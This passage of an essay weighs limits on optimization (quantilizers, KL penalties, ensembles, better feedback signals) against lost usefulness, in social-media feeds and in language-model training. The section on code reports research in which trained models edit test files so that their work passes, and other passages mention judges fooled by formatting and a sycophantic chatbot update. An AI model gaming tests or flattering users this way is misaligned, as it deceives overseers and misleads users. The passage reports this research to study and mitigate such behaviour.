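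Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about later recommendations. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm towards what they value only if they look ahead beyond a critical horizon. Otherwise, the recommendations follow the algorithm's objective. Users may need to look far ahead, especially if most others like the tempting items and the algorithm can't yet identify the users who differ.

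A signal that takes little effort to send greatly reduces the burden. In the model, a user can press a button that has no direct benefit but shows that they don't want this kind of item. They can then keep watching without misleading the algorithm about their interests. This supports adding simple feedback buttons to feeds, provided that the ranking responds to them, as the algorithm in the model always does.

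People also say they want more control. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with new features. Sliders set how much the feed relied on different kinds of data, such as searches, friends' activity or location, and a diary recorded how the user's actions had changed their recommendations. Participants wanted to actively influence personalization, and the features helped them understand it. But interviews about a mock-up can't show how many people would adjust such settings in everyday use.

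The experiment on X gives a better idea of what people do. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants, 76% were using the default algorithmic feed, although X offered a chronological feed in a separate tab. Some of them surely preferred the algorithmic feed, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have liked to switch but never did. The 24% on the chronological feed used X more often and were more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%). A control that people have to find and choose may therefore protect experienced users better than others.

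This makes the default the most important setting, and the platform has to choose it. The best arrangement is probably a moderate default limit for everyone, with a visible control that lets each person raise or lower it. The limit would protect people who never change their settings, and the control would answer much of the objection that the limit is paternalistic. None of the experiments has tested this combination.

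### What European law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed can satisfy this rule. Platforms may keep the profiled feed as the default, and the alternative doesn't have to be diverse.

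A Dutch case showed how much the design of the switch matters. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in summary proceedings brought by Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a non-profiled feed back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to make the option easier for Dutch users to reach and to preserve their choice. Meta said it would appeal.

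The feed experiments suggest that this right is useful but limited, because a chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy content and may still show posts from accounts that the algorithm helped people find.

The European Commission has addressed the design of the main feed. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. It suggested changes including effective screen-time breaks and adjustments to the recommender. These would protect people who never open a settings menu, but would also apply to people who are happy with the feed as it is.

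## How much usefulness is lost, and are there cheaper protections?

A default limit restricts a system's helpful behaviour as well as its harmful behaviour, so Shah and colleagues doubt that satisficers and quantilizers are worth the loss in performance.

A quantilizer can lose a lot of usefulness because its guarantee caps the probability of brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose an ordinary attempt at a hard research problem succeeds once in a million tries, and a reliable checker can recognize a success. An unrestricted system could keep searching until it found a solution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would return one at most once in ten thousand runs, and the restriction wouldn't make anyone safer, because the checker could already identify a correct solution. Reducing q would allow a higher success rate but weaken the guarantee by the same factor.

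Marklund and colleagues call for moderate optimization pressure in their Goldilocks' Law, but concede that limiting optimization also caps the value a system can produce. They consider reducing the risk without losing capability an open problem.

But Shah and colleagues' April 2025 verdict is a prediction about designs that were mostly untested in frontier systems. Defenders of limits can also reply that the loss of usefulness depends on the task. It is small where ordinary behaviour is already good, and worth accepting where the proxy is poor and its errors are severe. Choosing the next video may meet all three conditions, but the research problem meets none of them.

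### Lost score and lost value

A designer can measure how a limit affects usefulness by running the same system at several levels of optimization pressure and plotting true value against proxy score. Limiting optimization hurts the user where true value is still rising with the proxy score and helps where it is falling. A company that tracks only the proxy will count both as losses, so the plot needs a measure of true value that the system isn't trained on, such as hidden tests for code or later interviews with users. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use.

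The invented catalogue shows how different the two losses can be. The last column below is for a second catalogue, in which filler replaces the compulsive clips, so the proxy ranks everything correctly.

| Limit | Proxy score, original catalogue | True value, original catalogue | True value, no compulsive clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −5 | 1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
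| Best of three | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the original catalogue, the limits lower the proxy score by 39% to 48%, which the company would see as a severe loss, but the user gains more than 5.6 points per clip. In the second catalogue, the user loses between 0.01 and 0.25 points per clip.

A limit that is usually unnecessary can therefore be justified by the severe error it guards against. A designer who doesn't know which catalogue the feed has should accept even the KL penalty, which loses the most usefulness of the three limits, if the chance of compulsive clips is above about 4%. For the quantilizer, the threshold is about 0.2%. Both figures depend on the invented harm of −5 and on settings that suit the original catalogue.

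They also depend on a good base distribution. If only 1% of the second catalogue were useful and the rest were filler, the same quantilizer would deliver a true value of about 0.21 instead of 1. This is an example of Shah and colleagues' objection, because the proxy is sound but the limit prevents the system from using it.

A designer can safely do without a limit if the proxy is accurate everywhere. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), if the proxy score of every available policy is within ε of its true value, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. The loss reaches 2ε when the proxy overrates the chosen policy by ε and underrates the best one by ε. But the error bound has to hold for every policy the optimizer could choose, and tests on ordinary behaviour can't establish that. In the original catalogue, for example, the proxy is within 0.4 of true value for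 99% of clips and wrong by 6 for the rest.

### Mathematics and code

The case for leaving a system unrestricted is strongest for mathematics problems with known answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking the final answer to such a problem is nearly the same as checking what the designers want, so a model has little to exploit.

Some developers have already dropped the KL penalty for such tasks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the best strength for the penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics.

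The loss of usefulness can be small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 41.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before training, 53.4% after training with a KL penalty and 54.0% after training without one. The penalty therefore reduced the improvement by about a twentieth. The loss can be much larger with a heavier penalty, which in *PrAg-PO* (2026) delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially lower.

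The penalty can lower performance on some tasks while protecting other abilities. *APO* (2025) compared training an image-reasoning model with and without the penalty. Removing it improved the model's scores on reasoning tasks but lowered them on general tests, because the model forgot more of what it had known. A developer who measured only reasoning would have overestimated how much usefulness the penalty took away.

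Code is riskier, because a model that can edit files may be able to change the test instead of solving the problem. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward comes from a separate check against the original puzzle.

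Of eight models trained directly on the proxy, only two learned to cheat. The process was then repeated with models first trained on examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. One model that had not previously learned to cheat ended up cheating in over 96% of its final answers.

They tried several remedies on this model, and all of them reduced cheating to below 20%. The effect on true reward varied far more:

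- Removing the cheating examples before training gave a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of any remedy.
- Reducing the reward for answers that cheated let true reward recover and keep improving.
- A mild instruction not to alter the test left true reward near 0.4, and a stricter one drove it to zero.

The rate of cheating alone doesn't show this difference. The two best remedies don't limit optimization. They work because cheating is easy to detect here. The penalty needs only a program that detects when a file has changed, and the clean data needs one check of a fixed set of examples. A general limit on optimization is hard to justify when cheating is this easy to detect.

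Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, similarly conclude that the KL penalty helps only if the starting model is better than what training would otherwise produce. They trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Strengthening the penalty cut the model's true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Repairing the checker could work much better, depending on which errors they fixed. Two repairs that removed equally many errors could produce models whose accuracy differed by as much as 38 percentage points. The errors worth fixing first were those the model already made on many different problems.

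### Open-ended advice

Most advice is harder to check than arithmetic, so developers rely on reward models or on people's approval. A limit can then make a model more useful, as in the chi-squared penalty experiment, where the true reward collapsed without a penalty. But even with a penalty, the trained model was only slightly better than the starting model, so a cautious developer might have skipped the optimization.

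*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained a model on mathematics, using the model's confidence in its own answers as the proxy reward. The strength of the KL penalty barely affected results on mathematics tests, but it greatly affected accuracy on programming tasks, which the training had not covered. This supports the defenders' view that a limit is more useful when the proxy gives little outside information about quality.

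Stopping training at signs of reward hacking can preserve more usefulness than a KL penalty, which restrains every training step. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a chatbot. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those from a model trained with a KL penalty, which had restricted what the model could learn. This approach depends on the detector recognizing the problem.

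Ackermann and colleagues suggest another method, *gradient regularization*, which doesn't require keeping the model close to its starting point. It adds a penalty during training when small changes to the model would sharply change the reward. They reason that an exploit often depends on some odd detail, such as formatting that causes a judge to misgrade an answer, so a small change to the model can lose the high score. The method did better than a KL penalty in their experiments on chatbot training and mathematics, and it stopped a small model from exploiting a language-model judge.

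They acknowledge that the method may not help when the reward is wrong over a broad region. Flattery could easily be such a case. If a reward model scores agreement highly however the chatbot words it, small changes won't lower the score, so the method won't detect the problem.

### Making the system doubt its score

A designer can also train several reward models and use their disagreement as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores from such an *ensemble*: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance.

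Suppose three reward models score the catalogue's compulsive clips at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, and all three score useful clips at 0.6. The average for compulsive clips is 0.8, so a feed that ranks by the average still shows them. Their lowest score is 0.4, so a feed that ranks by the minimum shows only useful clips. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average also works if the multiplier is above 2.5, because the variance for compulsive clips is 0.08. Both rules let the feed optimize fully, and in this example the user loses no usefulness.

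The method fails if all three models score compulsive clips at 1.0. Models that learn from the same viewing logs or the same raters tend to share mistakes, and if they all overrate flattery, their scores won't disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title fairly states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes related methods that use a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the most likely one. These methods have the same weakness, because they guard only against errors that show up as uncertainty in the estimate.

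Shah and colleagues discuss a broader version called *minimax regret*. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available, and the agent picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. If a useful clip is certainly worth 0.6 and a compulsive one might be worth either 1 or −5, the worst possible regret is 0.4 for the useful clip and 5.6 for the compulsive one, so the agent shows the useful clip. Shah and colleagues expect the purest forms of this approach to lose a lot of performance too, but they think designers may be able to reduce the loss while keeping the safety benefit. As with ensembles, the method only protects against a bad possibility if someone has included it.

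Marklund and colleagues favor having the system keep learning what people want while it runs. Their theorems about catastrophe concern a fixed objective, so they might not apply to one that people can keep correcting. But poor feedback could undermine this protection. The GPT-4o update, which used fresh ratings from users, made the model more sycophantic.

A direct penalty on influence is more targeted than any of these. In Carroll's simulated recommender, penalizing the system for moving users outside a range of "safe shifts" lowered engagement but made the feed far better by users' original preferences, so users seem to lose little usefulness in the simulation. On a real platform, the penalty would depend on a good model of how recommendations change people, and the company would still lose engagement.

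### Better signals for feeds

Lost proxy score and lost true value seem to differ most in feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds according to what they said they wanted. Their feeds had less in common with the engagement-maximizing feed than randomly generated feeds did. A platform that moved towards users' own choices could therefore lose more engagement than one that shuffled its posts.

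Asking people what they want has its own risks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on interviews with feeds that people set up through a structured form. People preferred each kind to a baseline feed about equally often, but those who were interviewed were more likely to feel strongly, either for their new feed or against it. An average would hide this, so a platform should count how many users are worse off as well as measure the average gain.

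Platforms already use surveys on a large scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well videos match their interests and using the answers in ranking. Meta credits this with better recommendations and higher satisfaction. Unlike a limit on optimization, a better proxy can raise both true value and the company's own measures, as the new enjoyment model for YouTube Shorts also did.

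*Bridging-based ranking*, which promotes posts that appeal across political divides, is another alternative. In Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment, the two feeds that significantly reduced polarization reduced it by almost the same amount but had different drawbacks.

| Feed | Change in polarization | Change in reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| More bridging posts, fewer toxic ones | −0.042 standard deviations | None significant |
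| Added news, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations | −0.068 standard deviations |

Re-ranking seems to reduce usefulness for users less than adding news does. One possible reason is that the added news displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

### Losing users to rivals

A platform that limits its optimization may lose users to one that doesn't. The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on platform safety, summarizes the evidence in *Ranking by Engagement*. In experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds spend substantially more time on the platform than users with chronological feeds, and are substantially more likely to keep using it in the long run. The most engaging content is also often low-quality, such as clickbait and scams.

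Companies care more about *retention* (whether people keep coming back) than about any single click. According to the Integrity Institute, their leaders would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small increase in retention. Companies may therefore accept protections that lower engagement today but keep users for longer.

Some signals do seem to achieve this. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Meta researchers, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. The researchers then trained a model to predict these answers for every video, and used the predictions to move videos up or down the feed. In a 14-day experiment, this had the following effects:

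| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% |
| Likes | +0.169% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% |

The increase in sessions is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of 0.026 points, but on a platform with a billion sessions a day, the estimate would amount to about 300,000 more each day. The reductions in complaints are larger and more certain. This platform apparently gave users a somewhat better feed at no commercial cost.

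The study also shows where commercial incentives stop helping. Bakhshi and colleagues also tested asking people whether a video had been worth their time. The answer is closer to true value, but it didn't improve predictions of who would return, so a company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention would drop this one. Optimizing for the question it kept could also favor compulsive clips, since someone may correctly expect to come back for more of something they regret watching. Answers to the two questions were fairly strongly correlated, at 0.63, so a feed that improves on one will probably tend to improve on the other, but the answers would differ for a harmful habit that keeps people coming back.

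Protecting users need not reduce engagement. Four of Stray and colleagues' five feeds appeared to increase use of X, though the same four appeared to reduce use of Facebook and Reddit. The researchers conclude that we can't assume every platform has already reached the point where helping society must hurt business. X's ranking may have been inefficient, in which case better alternatives were available that wouldn't reduce engagement. Once a platform has adopted them, further protection would start to reduce use.

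The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which other ways of ranking posts helped people form more accurate and less polarized beliefs. The researchers warn that platforms may still resist such rankings if they threaten the business model. A rule that applied to every large platform would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of adopting them, although people could still spend their time on something the rule didn't cover.

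Someone independent of the company would also have to measure true value, because a company can choose the survey that suits it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that outside surveys of user regret could check whether platforms serve people's long-term preferences. If a limit reduced watch time but not regret, it would have hurt the company without clearly helping anyone. If regret also fell, at least some of the lost watch time was time that users didn't want to spend.
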